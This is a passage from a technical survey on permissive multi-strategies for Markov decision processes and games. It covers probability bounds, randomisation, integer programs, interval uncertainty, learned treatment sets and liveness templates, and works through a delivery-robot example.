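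With that assumption, the union argument explains why Ramadge and Wonham's cat-and-mouse problem has a single solution that gives the animals the most freedom. Their requirement that both animals can always return to their starting rooms goes beyond safety, but the union preserves it too. Any sequence of moves that the combined supervisor allows is one that at least one original supervisor allows, and that supervisor leaves a way back open. The animals must have a way back, but they don't have to take it.

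Bernet and colleagues proved the corresponding result for two-player games without chance. In a safety game, where a player wins by avoiding certain positions, the rule "stay among the winning positions" allows every behaviour that any winning strategy allows, including strategies that remember the past. Conversely, they proved that any game with such a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game, meaning that one could relabel its positions as good and bad without changing that strategy. Goals that require a system to keep making progress generally have no largest winning strategy.

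*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a method for finding the safe states. It works backwards from the bad states, marking an action as unsafe as soon as one of its possible outcomes is unsafe, and a state as unsafe once all its actions are. When nothing is left to mark, the unmarked actions in the unmarked states form the most permissive set. The method handles each unsafe state only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model.

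Schmalz and Jain nevertheless call this method unusable in practice on their problems because there are too many unsafe states to work through. Their preferred algorithm starts from an existing strategy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe. It is often much faster and still runs in polynomial time in the worst case, whereas an earlier algorithm for the task can take exponential time. Their algorithm stops when it has found one safe strategy. That is enough to determine whether a state is safe, which is what they need for testing learned policies, but it doesn't give an operator the full set of safe actions.

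The backward method marks every state of the delivery robot as unsafe. Both ways over the second stretch can end in a breakdown, so the halfway point is unsafe, which makes the depot unsafe too. No multi-strategy can therefore guarantee that the robot never breaks down. An engineer who wants any guarantee has to accept some probability of failure, and the union argument no longer works with a probability bound.

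### Why probability and cost bounds can have several

The robot has two optimal sets, and their union is unsound because it allows the short way on both stretches. A most permissive set would have to contain both optimal sets, so none exists.

Requiring a probability of arrival of at least 0.90 limits the total risk of failure to 0.10, and all the allowed actions share that limit. One short way and one slow way have a combined risk of about 0.07, and two short ways have about 0.12, so only the first combination is within the limit.

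The same is true of expected costs and of costs that involve no chance. Suppose a vehicle has 5 litres of fuel for two stretches, each with a flat road that uses 2 litres and a mountain road that uses 3. A policy can allow the mountain road on either stretch but not on both, because taking it twice would use 6 litres. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example for their near-optimality condition, with a margin of 5 per cent and no randomness. Their example has two maximal sets whose union exceeds the margin.

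A most permissive set can still exist under a probability bound. If the robot had to arrive with probability at least 0.88, all four pairs would be sound together, so the multi-strategy that allows everything would be most permissive. If it had to arrive with probability at least 0.95, only the slow way on both stretches would be sound, so allowing only that would be most permissive. Two rival sets exist only when the required probability is above 0.8836 and at most 0.9306, because the robot can then take the faster way on either stretch but not on both.

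### Rules that remember the first choice

The robot's operator could have more freedom if the rule depended on which way the robot took on the first stretch. Such a rule could allow both ways at the depot. At the halfway point, it could allow both ways if the robot came by the slow way and only the slow way if it came by the short one. The worst case would still be 0.9306, since the operator could take the short way at most once. This rule allows three of the four possible routes, all except short followed by short, while each of the two optimal sets without memory allows only two.

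Memory therefore affects the two guarantees differently. An operator with memory can't push the worst case of a fixed multi-strategy below its calculated value, but a multi-strategy with memory can allow more at the same worst case. A claim that a set is optimally permissive therefore applies only to the kind of rule considered. Huynh and colleagues, for example, consider only rules without memory.

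To compute the better rule, one can split the halfway point into two states, one for each way of getting there, and optimise on the larger model. The plain count then gives a tie. The rule just described allows five of the six pairs in the larger model, but so does a multi-strategy that forbids only the short way at the depot, and one of its five pairs is a second short way in a state that the robot can no longer reach. The dynamic penalty breaks the tie correctly. With a penalty of 1 for each disallowed pair, the restriction at the depot incurs a penalty of 1, while the restriction after a short way incurs a penalty of 0.94, the chance that a robot sent by the short way reaches the halfway point.

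Bernet and colleagues compare rules by the behaviours they allow. This also avoids the tie, because options in unreachable states add no behaviour. Under this comparison, the robot's rule with memory allows every behaviour that any sound rule allows. Bernet and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy. They proved that such a permissive strategy always exists in the games they study, although it may need memory.

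Bouyer and colleagues studied games without chance in which the aim is to reach a goal. They found that when penalties are summed along the worst run, a multi-strategy without memory can achieve the lowest penalty. An algorithm can find such a multi-strategy in polynomial time. With discounted or averaged penalties, an optimal multi-strategy may need memory.

Memory doesn't always produce a most permissive rule, even for a simple probability bound. Suppose a robot must arrive with probability at least 0.90. It leaves by the north gate or the south gate, each with probability one half, and then has one stretch to cover. On either side, the slow way fails with probability 0.01 and the short way with probability 0.16. If the rule allows the short way on one side only, the worst-case probability of arriving is (0.84 + 0.99)/2 = 0.915, which meets the requirement. If the rule allows it on both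 sides, that probability falls to 0.84, which is too low. The designer therefore has to choose a side in advance. Memory doesn't help, because each robot passes through only one gate and has made no earlier choice that the rule could take into account.

### Choosing the allowed set at random

Both of the robot's optimal sets leave some of the permitted risk unused, since their worst case is 0.9306 and the requirement is 0.90. A randomised multi-strategy can use it. In each state it draws the set of allowed actions at random, with fixed probabilities, and the operator then chooses freely from the set that came up. Its local penalty is the average over the possible draws:

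pen(θ, s) = Σ θ(s)(B) · Σ ψ(s, a), summed over the possible sets B, and for each B over the actions a not in B

where θ(s)(B) is the probability of drawing the set B.

Suppose the operator may always take either way at the depot. At the halfway point, software allows both ways with probability r and only the slow way otherwise. An operator who takes every short way on offer gets from the halfway point to the goal with probability 0.94r + 0.99(1 − r), or 0.99 − 0.05r, and completes the whole trip with probability 0.94 × (0.99 − 0.05r). This is at least 0.90 when r is at most about 0.65. Setting r to 0.65 gives a static penalty of 0.35, compared with 1 for the best multi-strategy that doesn't use randomness. Randomising evenly over both stretches would lower the penalty only slightly, to just under 0.35.

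Dräger and colleagues prove the general point with an even smaller model. It has one decision between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, a requirement to earn at least 0.5 on average, and a penalty of 1 for blocking the worthless action. A fixed set of allowed actions has to block it, which incurs the full penalty of 1. Blocking it half the time earns an average of 0.5 even in the worst case, and the expected penalty is 0.5. Randomness doesn't help ordinary strategies satisfy properties of this kind, but it helps here because the designer is trading the reward against the penalty. Dräger and colleagues also show that randomising between two sets per state is always enough. With static penalties, a randomised optimum may not exist.

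The random draw improves the chosen measure, but it would be hard to explain to the operator. On about one trip in three, the software would forbid the short way over the second stretch for no reason connected with that trip. The guarantee also depends on the operator accepting the draw. If the operator could cancel and repeat a request until the short way came up, the worst case would fall back to 0.8836. For a doctor and a patient, who would expect the same symptoms to lead to the same options, a fixed set is easier to defend even though it allows less on average.

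### A unique set at the price of size

Another way to get a single answer is to go back to testing actions one by one. Milani Fard and Pineau's cautious filter does this, allowing for the full permitted loss in all later states, and they call the resulting set the conservative policy. The test compares each action with the best achievable values, which don't depend on what else the set allows, so the union of two sets that pass also passes. The conservative policy is therefore unique, for the same reason that the largest set satisfying a safety requirement is.

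The conservative policy can forbid harmless actions. With a margin of 10 per cent, the delivery robot's operator could take any way on either stretch, because taking the short way on both gives 0.8836, which is above the depot's threshold of 0.8821. The policy still forbids the short way on the first stretch.

Milani Fard and Pineau also state that every maximal near-optimal set includes the conservative policy, but the delivery robot is a counterexample. With a margin of 6 per cent, the conservative policy allows only the slow way on the first stretch and both ways on the second. Allowing both ways on the first stretch and only the slow way on the second is also near-optimal and maximal, but this set doesn't include the conservative policy because it excludes the short way on the second stretch. Milani Fard and Pineau argue that adding the conservative actions to any near-optimal set keeps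 it within the margin. They overlook actions already in the set that are acceptable only because the operator can lose nothing later.

The error matters because their search for the largest set starts from the conservative policy and only adds to it. In the variant with two short ways over the first stretch, this search would stop at three pairs, although a near-optimal set with four exists. Its result is always sound but may not be optimally permissive.

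Milani Fard and Pineau applied the search to data from a clinical trial with more than 4,000 patients suffering from depression, who went through up to four steps of treatment. The state consists of the treatment step and the patient's score on a standard scale of symptoms, divided into four bands. There are 19 treatments, and the aim is to maximise the chance of remission. For the second step, the allowed set grows with the tolerance, the fraction of the best achievable chance that the doctor may give up:

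| Symptom score | Tolerance 0 | Added at 0.01 | Added at 0.015 | Added at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | cognitive therapy | none | sertraline | bupropion; citalopram with buspirone |
| 9 to 11 | citalopram with bupropion | none | citalopram with cognitive therapy | none |
| 12 to 15 | venlafaxine | none | citalopram with buspirone | cognitive therapy |
| 16 to 27 | cognitive therapy | citalopram with cognitive therapy | none | none |

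The number of allowed pairs in this step rises from 4 to 5, then 8, then 11. At a tolerance of 0.02, a patient whose best chance of remission is 50 per cent would still have at least a 49 per cent chance, and a doctor would have between two and four treatments to choose from instead of one. That is a lot of choice for a small loss, if the model is right. Milani Fard and Pineau estimated the model's probabilities from the frequencies in the trial and treated them as exact, but a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance when the patients are divided among many treatments.

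They suggest that a doctor could keep the whole table at hand, using the columns with a low tolerance when relying more on the system and those with a higher tolerance when relying more on their own judgement. Switching columns is safe here because each set contains the one before it. Whatever the doctor picks also belongs to the set for 0.02, so the total loss stays within 2 per cent. The definition of a largest set does not guarantee this nesting. A higher tolerance can allow two actions that together exclude one from the smaller set, and a doctor who then mixed the columns could lose more than any column permits.

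## Computing a sound set and allowing for uncertain probabilities

Checking one multi-strategy takes a single calculation, but finding the best one requires a search. The delivery robot has only nine multi-strategies, but a model with twenty states and two actions in each has 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. Milani Fard and Pineau, Dräger and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Huynh and colleagues all search using a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs include the commercial packages Gurobi and CPLEX.

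### A yes/no variable for each action

The program has a variable y(s, a) for each action in each state, which is 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. It also has a number x(s) between 0 and 1 for each state, which stands for the worst-case probability of arriving from there. With D for the depot and H for the halfway point, the delivery robot's program is:

maximise y(D, slow) + y(D, short) + y(H, slow) + y(H, short), subject to

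y(D, slow) + y(D, short) ≥ 1

y(H, slow) + y(H, short) ≥ 1

x(D) ≥ 0.90

x(H) ≤ 0.99 + (1 − y(H, slow))

x(H) ≤ 0.94 + (1 − y(H, short))

x(D) ≤ 0.99 · x(H) + (1 − y(D, slow))

x(D) ≤ 0.94 · x(H) + (1 − y(D, short))

The first two constraints leave the operator at least one action in each state, and the third is the requirement. Each of the other four applies to one action, and the term 1 − y switches it on or off. If the multi-strategy allows the action, the term is 0 and x can't exceed the value that action gives. If it doesn't, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect. Expected costs can exceed 1, so programs for them multiply the term by a constant M large enough to switch the constraint off.

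The robot's program is small enough to solve by hand. Allowing all four actions forces x(H) down to 0.94 and x(D) down to 0.8836, which breaks the requirement. There are four ways to allow three actions. Dropping the slow way on either stretch leaves x(D) at 0.8836 or less, because the operator can still take the short way twice. Dropping the short way on either stretch allows x(D) to reach 0.9306, which meets the requirement. The maximum is therefore three allowed actions, and two multi-strategies attain it.

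Nothing in the program favours either set, so which one the solver returns depends on details such as the order in which it tries values. Dräger and colleagues break ties by preferring the higher worst-case value at the start, but that leaves the tie here because both values are 0.9306. Milani Fard and Pineau add up the worst-case values of all states, weighted by how often the process starts in each, and note that these weights can settle a tie. If some robots started from the halfway point, their tie-break would pick the set that allows only the slow way from there. That set is safer for those robots, but the operator might want the choice there. An engineer who knows the operator's preference has to write it into the objective.

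The program above doesn't rule out endless loops. If the operator may also wait at the halfway point, the constraint for waiting is x(H) ≤ x(H), which is always true, so the operator could wait forever. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by giving each state a rank. In any state with a positive value, each allowed action must either earn something at once or have a possible outcome of lower rank. Waiting leads only back to the halfway point, which can't rank below itself, so the program has to forbid it. Huynh and colleagues instead assume that an earlier step has already removed such loops from the model.

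### Why the search can take exponentially long

Solvers usually begin by letting the yes/no variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that is quick to solve. For the robot, the best fractional answer is about 3.98 allowed actions. The true count is a whole number, so it can't exceed 3, and a solver that has found a set of three can stop. On larger models, the fractional answer is often further above the best set found. The solver then picks a variable and solves the problem again twice, once with the variable fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1. In the worst case, the number of these branches doubles with every variable.

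A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this entirely. Dräger and colleagues proved that finding an optimally permissive multi-strategy is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof translates the knapsack problem into a multi-strategy problem. In the knapsack problem, each item i has a value vᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the question is whether some selection has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W.

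In the translation, a robot goes to one of n places, each with probability 1/n. At place i, one action reaches the goal with probability vᵢ and another never does. Forbidding the useless action incurs a penalty of wᵢ. The worst-case probability of reaching the goal from place i is 0 if the multi-strategy allows the useless action and vᵢ if it forbids it. Requiring the robot to reach the goal with probability at least V/n, at a total penalty of at most W, is then the same as packing the knapsack.

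Suppose there are three places with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, weights 6, 5 and 5, and a weight limit of 10. The first place has the highest value per unit of weight, but choosing it leaves a weight of only 4, so neither of the others fits. The best selection is the other two, with a total value of 1.1. Rules of thumb that restrict the most rewarding place first can therefore miss the optimum.

This proof needs penalties of different sizes. With equal penalties the knapsack is easy to pack, since one simply takes the most valuable items. The plain count is hard for another reason, which is that restrictions can depend on one another. Suppose chance picks a road, the operator drives to either of the two towns it joins, and each town has one good action and one that always fails. A trip on that road is safe in the worst case only if the multi-strategy forbids the bad action in both towns. Making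 as many roads as possible safe with k restrictions then includes the question of whether some k towns are all directly joined to one another, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. (Giving each road many duplicate actions for reaching each town makes it too expensive to restrict the choice of town instead.)

Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that their own version, which sets a limit in every state, was equally hard, but had no proof. Their alternative to the integer program is a search that adds one action at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the set becomes unsound, because adding more actions cannot make it sound again. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of actions it can add.

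### Stopping early

Solvers improve their answer step by step, and every intermediate answer satisfies all the constraints. A set obtained by stopping early is therefore sound, though it may not be optimal. If a solver's first answer for the delivery robot allows only the slow way on both stretches, the operator can safely use that set while the solver searches for a third action to allow.

The amount of permissiveness lost by stopping the solver early is unpredictable. Dräger and colleagues also computed multi-strategies that draw the allowed set at random, with probabilities in steps of 1/100, 1/200 or 1/300. Every multi-strategy available with steps of 1/100 is also available with steps of 1/300, so the finer steps can't make the optimum worse. Yet after five minutes on one small model, the penalty was 12.27 with the coarsest steps and 17.18 with the finest. The finer steps made the program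 larger, and the solver was further from the optimum when time ran out. Both multi-strategies were sound and more permissive than the best non-random one, which had a penalty of 19.13.

Early stopping also fails if the solver hasn't yet found any answer. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a model of agents forming teams, where the solver found no feasible set within an hour. Starting the solver with a sound single strategy should help, since ordinary methods find one quickly and it counts as a multi-strategy with one action per state.

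Solvers also work with rounded numbers. Dräger and colleagues report that CPLEX once returned a suboptimal set as optimal, but they saw no such error with Gurobi. Rounding could in principle affect soundness too, when the worst case lies very close to the bound. Recomputing the worst-case value of the finished set with a separate program guards against this and takes little extra work.

### Which models the solvers can handle

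The times below are for the larger models in two of the studies. Both times for Dräger and colleagues were measured with their two speed-ups, one of which narrows the range of x(s) in advance to what is achievable in each state. The two times for Chen and colleagues are for a narrow and a wide range of preferences between two goals.

| Study | Model | States | Time to find an optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
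| Dräger and colleagues | choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 13 s (CPLEX), 48 s (Gurobi) |
| Dräger and colleagues | investing in a futures market | 21,593 | not within 5 min (CPLEX), 209 s (Gurobi) |
| Dräger and colleagues | forming teams, three agents | 12,476 | 0.3 s (CPLEX), 0.8 s (Gurobi) |
| Dräger and colleagues | forming teams, four agents | 96,666 | 185 s (CPLEX), 4 s (Gurobi) |
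| Chen and colleagues | drone watching a road network | 113,901 | 15 s, 44 s |
| Chen and colleagues | scheduling tasks on processors | 57,086 | 133 s, 15 s |
| Chen and colleagues | forming teams | 12,475 | not within 1 hour |

The number of states does not reliably predict how long a model takes to solve. Both studies modelled team formation with almost the same number of states, but one solved it in under a second and the other failed to solve it. Their programs differ because Chen and colleagues must keep each goal between a lower and an upper bound, while Dräger and colleagues have a single bound. The drone model is nine times as large as the team formation model, yet it took less than a minute. But with the narrow preferences, its optimal multi-strategy offers a choice in only one of 113,901 states, so the operator gains almost nothing over a single strategy.

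Dräger and colleagues computed one ordinary strategy in less than six seconds on every model. The extra time needed to compute a set matters little for a plan made overnight, but it could rule out recomputing the set while the system is running.

### Probabilities known only within a range

All these programs treat the probabilities as exact. Suppose the short way really fails with probability 0.10 instead of 0.06. The worst case for either of the robot's optimal sets falls to 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, below the required 0.90. The guarantee then fails even though the solver's output was correct for the probabilities it was given and the operator stayed within the set.

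An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of one value. Any probabilities that lie within the bounds and add up to 1 are possible. Huynh and colleagues call a multi-strategy robust if the property holds for all of them, which adds one more "for every" to the definition of soundness:

for every σ that complies with θ, and for every P within the intervals: the property holds

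The worst-case calculation gains a second minimum:

W(s) = the minimum, over actions a in θ(s) and over P within the intervals, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)

This takes the worst probabilities at every step, so the result also covers probabilities that drift within their intervals during a trip.

Suppose every failure probability in the robot's model may be higher or lower by up to ε. At worst, the slow way then fails with probability 0.01 + ε and the short way with probability 0.06 + ε:

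| ε | Worst case, one short way allowed | Worst case, slow way only | Actions in the largest robustly sound set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9306 | 0.9801 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.9114 | 0.9604 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.8924 | 0.9409 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.8550 | 0.9025 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.8366 | 0.8836 | none exists |

At ε = 0.02, the operator has lost all choice, even though the short way may be no riskier than before. At ε = 0.05, even the most careful operator can't be sure of meeting the requirement. An engineer would then need better data or a lower requirement.

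Uncertainty also penalizes plans with more steps. In an example from Huynh and colleagues, a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can make one fast move, which succeeds with probability 0.78, or two consecutive moves at medium speed. With an ε of 0.05, the multi-strategy can allow both speeds at the start. With an ε of 0.1, it can allow only the fast one. Each medium-speed move is safer than the fast move, but the robot needs two of them, and the pessimistic value applies to each.

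### Two ways to write the worst case

The second minimum doesn't fit directly into a linear program, and Huynh and colleagues give two ways to express it. The first uses the fact that the worst probabilities always lie at a corner of the permitted region, where as many of them as possible have reached a bound. If the short way from the halfway point fails with probability between 0.02 and 0.10, there are two corners, and the program includes one constraint for each:

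x(H) ≤ 0.98 + (1 − y(H, short))

x(H) ≤ 0.90 + (1 − y(H, short))

With two possible outcomes this is easy, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

The second encoding replaces the corners with a calculation that starts from a value λ and, for each outcome s′, subtracts a penalty u(s′) multiplied by the highest probability of that outcome. The penalties must be large enough that λ − u(s′) never exceeds x(s′). For the short way, λ = 1 with a penalty of 1 for the breakdown and none for arrival gives x(H) ≤ 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.90, which is the worst corner. A second set of variables handles the lower bounds. The solver chooses λ and the penalties, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice gives exactly the worst case. The size of the encoding grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes.

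Both encodings produced equally permissive sets on all twelve benchmark models. The results for the largest version of each type are:

| Benchmark | States | Choices kept by a single strategy | Choices kept by the multi-strategy | Time, corners | Time, charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 26.19% | 99.33% | 145 s | 4 s |
| Semi-autonomous driving | 567 | 33.33% | 97.47% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
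| Obstacle course | 113,036 | 24.14% | 74.14% | 3 s | 15 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 50.00% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3 s |

These shares show that robust soundness can leave an operator a lot of freedom. Measuring how much freedom the uncertainty removes would require comparing them with results for the same models under exact probabilities.

The aircraft model has many outcomes per action, so the corner encoding needed 2.8 million constraints, while the other encoding needed about 60,000. The remaining models had few corners, and listing them was faster.

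The obstacle course and the driving model again show that the number of states matters little. The published percentages and variable counts imply that only 28 of the obstacle course's 113,036 states offer any choice, and those states have 116 actions in total. The driving model has 488 states with three actions each, and the solver had to find which 37 of the 1,464 actions to forbid. That took more than forty minutes, while a version about half the size took under a second.

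### Maximal sets and sets of policies

Huynh and colleagues contrast their count with the approach in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024), which also uses interval MDPs but removes unsafe actions to obtain what Reed and Lahijanian call a maximal set of safe policies, without scoring the set's size. Under a probability bound, there can be several maximal sets of different sizes, as in the variant of the delivery example with two short ways over the first stretch. Ranking these sets requires a count or some other measure.

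*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to escape this limit. It proves that its shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in the uncertain model, and describes an earlier shield for interval MDPs as "sound but overly conservative". This is consistent with the earlier finding that the delivery robot has no most permissive multi-strategy, because the new shield admits whole policies, including randomised ones, rather than a list of actions for each state.

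For the original robot with exact probabilities, suppose a policy takes the short way with probability p on the first stretch and q on the second. It is safe exactly when

(0.99 − 0.05p) · (0.99 − 0.05q) ≥ 0.90

This allows the policy that takes the short way only on the first stretch, the one that takes it only on the second, and one that takes it with probability 0.8 on each. It excludes the policy that always takes the short way on both. A list of allowed actions cannot describe this set of policies. A learning program can adjust its p and q before it acts, but a human operator would have to commit to probabilities in advance and then choose each action by a random draw. For a person choosing one action at a time, the multi-strategy is still easier to use, even though it allows less.

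### Where the intervals come from

An interval is only as reliable as its source. Suppose the figure of 0.06 comes from six failures in a hundred recorded trips. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 0.02 to 0.13. If the slow way's risk is known exactly, the robot's operator may take the short way on one stretch only if it fails with probability at most 0.0909. The interval extends above that limit, so a hundred trips don't justify allowing the short way. Sixty failures in a thousand trips do justify it, because they give an interval from about 0.046 to 0.077, which is entirely below the limit.

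A larger model needs many such intervals, and all of them have to be right. Out of a thousand 95 per cent intervals, about fifty will miss the true value. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole model, an engineer would have to make each interval much wider, which would remove actions from the sound set.

Reed and Lahijanian derive their intervals from recorded moves of a system, such as a spacecraft, whose law of motion is unknown. They fit a statistical model that predicts the next position with a bound on the error. They then divide the continuous space into finitely many regions and widen the transition probabilities between regions to cover the prediction error, the random disturbances and the differences within each region. The error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ, provided that the disturbances have a known maximum size and the unknown law is smooth to a degree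 that the user specifies beforehand. The smoothness assumption is hard to check because it concerns the function being estimated from the data.

Intervals can also protect against operators who know something the model leaves out. In the earlier icy-road example, an interval from 0 to 0.12 covers both icy and dry days, so a robustly sound set stays sound even if the operator takes the short way only in ice. But the worst case with one short way is then 0.99 × 0.88, about 0.871, so the set forbids the short way even for the sensible operator on dry days. If the software can observe the weather, it is better to add the weather to the state, because the set can then allow the short way when the road is dry.

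Interval models usually treat each action's uncertainty as independent of the others. Suppose a crosswind makes one short way riskier exactly when it makes the other safer, so that their failure probabilities are 0.09 and 0.03 or the other way round. Taking both succeeds with probability 0.91 × 0.97, about 0.883. In the interval model, both failure probabilities can be 0.09 on the same trip, which gives a success probability of only 0.828. If the requirement were 0.88, using the interval model would rule out a safe choice, which reduces the operator's freedom but doesn't break the guarantee.

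Omissions from the model are more dangerous. If the model leaves out the possibility that a bridge is closed, no interval around the other outcomes will account for it. Intervals also don't cover wrong sensor readings. Suppose the multi-strategy allows both ways on the first stretch and only the slow way on the second, but the position sensor fails to register the halfway point. The display still shows the options for the depot, so the operator can take the short way twice and arrive with probability 0.8836. This can happen even when the model has the risk of every road exactly right, because the operator is shown the set for the wrong state.

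### Learning the sets from patient records

In medicine there is often no model to put into a program, only records of what doctors did and how patients fared. Tang and colleagues learn a set of allowed actions directly from such records. They first estimate V*, the best achievable value in each state, with a standard learning method. Their algorithm then replays recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm forms a provisional set for s′, containing every action whose current estimated value is at least (1 − ζ) · V*(s′), and moves its estimate for (s, a) towards

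r + γ · (the lowest estimated value in the provisional set for s′)

If the provisional set is empty, the method uses the highest estimated value in s′ instead. It accounts for the worst action that the set allows later, whereas the simple filter assumes optimal play from then on.

For the delivery robot with a margin of 6 per cent, the procedure starts with the last stretch. Both ways pass there, which lowers the value of the halfway point to 0.94. At the depot, the slow way is then worth 0.9306 and the short way 0.8836, so only the slow way passes the threshold of 0.9213. The resulting set is sound, but the method always uses the permitted loss on later states first, so it would also allow only three actions in the variant where four are possible. In Tang and colleagues' tests on a chain of five states, its sets were as large as the integer program's for most margins and slightly smaller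 for two.

The method provably converges to a unique set if rewards are never negative and the process can't return to an earlier state. With loops, there may be no set to converge to. In the earlier example of two places, going left passes the threshold as long as the set forbids it, so the algorithm should allow it. Once the set allows it, its worst-case value drops to 0, and the algorithm should forbid it again. On a five-state chain with backward moves, a version of the method that is given the model did not converge for margins from 20 per cent up to just below 100 per cent. Adding the number of earlier visits to the state would remove the loops, but it would also make the model much larger and leave fewer records per state.

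For the sepsis test, Tang and colleagues used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients, with 48 measurements every four hours, and grouped the measurements into 750 states. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. With a margin of 5 per cent, half of the states had more than one allowed treatment, and healthier patients had more options on average.

None of the proved guarantees covers this application, because patients can return to an earlier state, deaths bring negative rewards, and V* is an estimate. In each state, the algorithm considered any treatment that appeared in at least five training records. With five records, one more death changes the observed survival rate by twenty percentage points, and the method has no intervals to reflect that uncertainty. According to the learned sets, very high doses of both fluids and blood-pressure drugs are equivalent to doing nothing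 for some patients. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that the choice hardly affects the outcome. Another possible explanation is that the 750 groups mix patients who need opposite treatments.

The evaluation can't settle the matter. On the test records, the doctors' own treatment averaged 73.1 points. Two statistical methods gave estimates of 91.6 and 92.2 for the best learned single policy, and 84.3 and 89.7 for the sets with a 5 per cent margin. Ignoring the discount, 73 points correspond to a survival rate of about 87 per cent and 92 points to about 96 per cent, and so large an improvement casts doubt on the estimates. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of such methods and say that finding the best treatment was not their main aim. Soundness also concerns the worst user, while the figures for the sets are estimates for an average one, a doctor who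 spreads 99 per cent of decisions over the allowed treatments and gives the remaining 1 per cent to others.

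## Goals that require progress: actions allowed sometimes but not for ever

The integer programs that compute sound sets forbid the robot's operator to wait at the halfway point, even just to let a lorry pass. A fixed set of allowed actions can't permit one wait without also permitting endless waiting, so goals that require progress need a different kind of rule.

### Waiting once and waiting forever

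Dräger and colleagues study the smallest case, which has two states. In the first, the operator may wait, which changes nothing, or go, which leads straight to the goal. Neither action carries any risk, and the robot must reach the goal with probability 1. A multi-strategy that allows both actions is unsound because it lets the operator wait for ever. Without randomness, the only sound multi-strategy allows only going. It is optimally permissive, but it forbids the operator to wait for a minute and then go.

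Suppose instead that software withdraws the option to wait with probability ε on each turn and otherwise allows both actions. Even an operator who waits at every opportunity then has to go eventually, so the multi-strategy is sound for every ε above 0. If forbidding the wait has a penalty of 1, the static penalty is ε, so a smaller ε is better. The penalty can be arbitrarily close to 0, but it is exactly 0 only if the software never withdraws the option, and that multi-strategy is unsound. This proves the theorem of Dräger and colleagues that, with static penalties, an optimally permissive randomised multi-strategy doesn't always exist.

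The static penalty does not depend on how long the robot may stand still. The most stubborn operator takes 1/ε turns on average to start the robot moving, which is 10 turns when ε is 0.1 and 1,000 when it is 0.001. The dynamic penalty adds ε for each of those turns, so the total is ε × 1/ε = 1 for any ε. By that measure, a tiny ε is no better than forbidding the wait. The example therefore can't show that an optimum may not exist under dynamic penalties either, and Dräger and colleagues leave that question open.

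A rule that remembers the past could allow up to five waits and then require going. This rule is sound, but so is one that allows six waits, which permits everything the first does and more. Zhu and De Giacomo prove in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* that this series of increasingly permissive rules has no end. If a rule always allows another wait, then waiting forever complies with it, so it is not sound. If it limits the number of waits, it excludes a strategy that waits once more and then goes, even though that strategy also reaches the goal. Unlike a pure safety requirement, "eventually go" therefore has no most permissive rule, even with unlimited memory.

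Zhu and De Giacomo solve this problem with two set-valued strategies. The "deferring" strategy allows every action after which the operator can still be sure of reaching the goal. The "non-deferring" strategy allows only actions that bring the goal one step closer. The operator may follow the first for any finite number of steps but must then switch to the second. In the small example, the first allows both actions and the second allows only going. Combined with the requirement to switch, the two describe every strategy that reaches the goal, and computing them takes little more work than computing a single strategy.

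### Conditions on the long run

The duty to switch is a condition on the whole run rather than on any one choice. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, build such conditions into what they call a strategy template. They study games without chance in which a controller and its environment take turns, and they use three kinds of condition:

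| Kind | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | never take it |
| Co-live action | take it only finitely often |
| Live group of actions | take at least one of them infinitely often, if the run keeps returning to a state where one of them starts |

Marking waiting as co-live is enough for the wait-or-go example. Going at once, after one wait or after a million waits follows this template, and only waiting forever doesn't.

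A live group that contains only the action "go" would work equally well here, but it differs from marking the wait as co-live if the robot has to make deliveries forever. An operator who waits once before each trip waits infinitely often. The co-live condition would forbid this harmless habit, while the live group permits it because the operator also goes infinitely often.

The algorithm for a recurring goal works backwards from the goal. In each round, it finds the states from which the operator can move into the region already covered, and makes those moves one live group. Its worst-case running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, the same as for an algorithm that finds a single winning strategy. Finding a multi-strategy with the lowest penalty is NP-hard, but computing a template avoids that search because it doesn't maximise any measure of permissiveness.

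Templates are also easy to combine. An engineer can compute one for each requirement and impose all their conditions together, unless they conflict. In one kind of conflict, the only action that could satisfy a live group is also co-live, so the operator would have to take it both infinitely often and only finitely often. The algorithm then adds a requirement to eventually stop visiting the state where this conflict occurs, and computes the templates again. This can miss solutions in principle, but in tests on 1,400 games it found every state from which the controller could win.

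To extract a single strategy from a template without conflicts, one simply deletes the unsafe and co-live actions and alternates between those that remain. In the wait-or-go example, only going remains, so the result is the strict rule again. The operator is therefore free to wait only if they, or the software acting for them, work from the template rather than from the extracted strategy.

### What soundness means for a template

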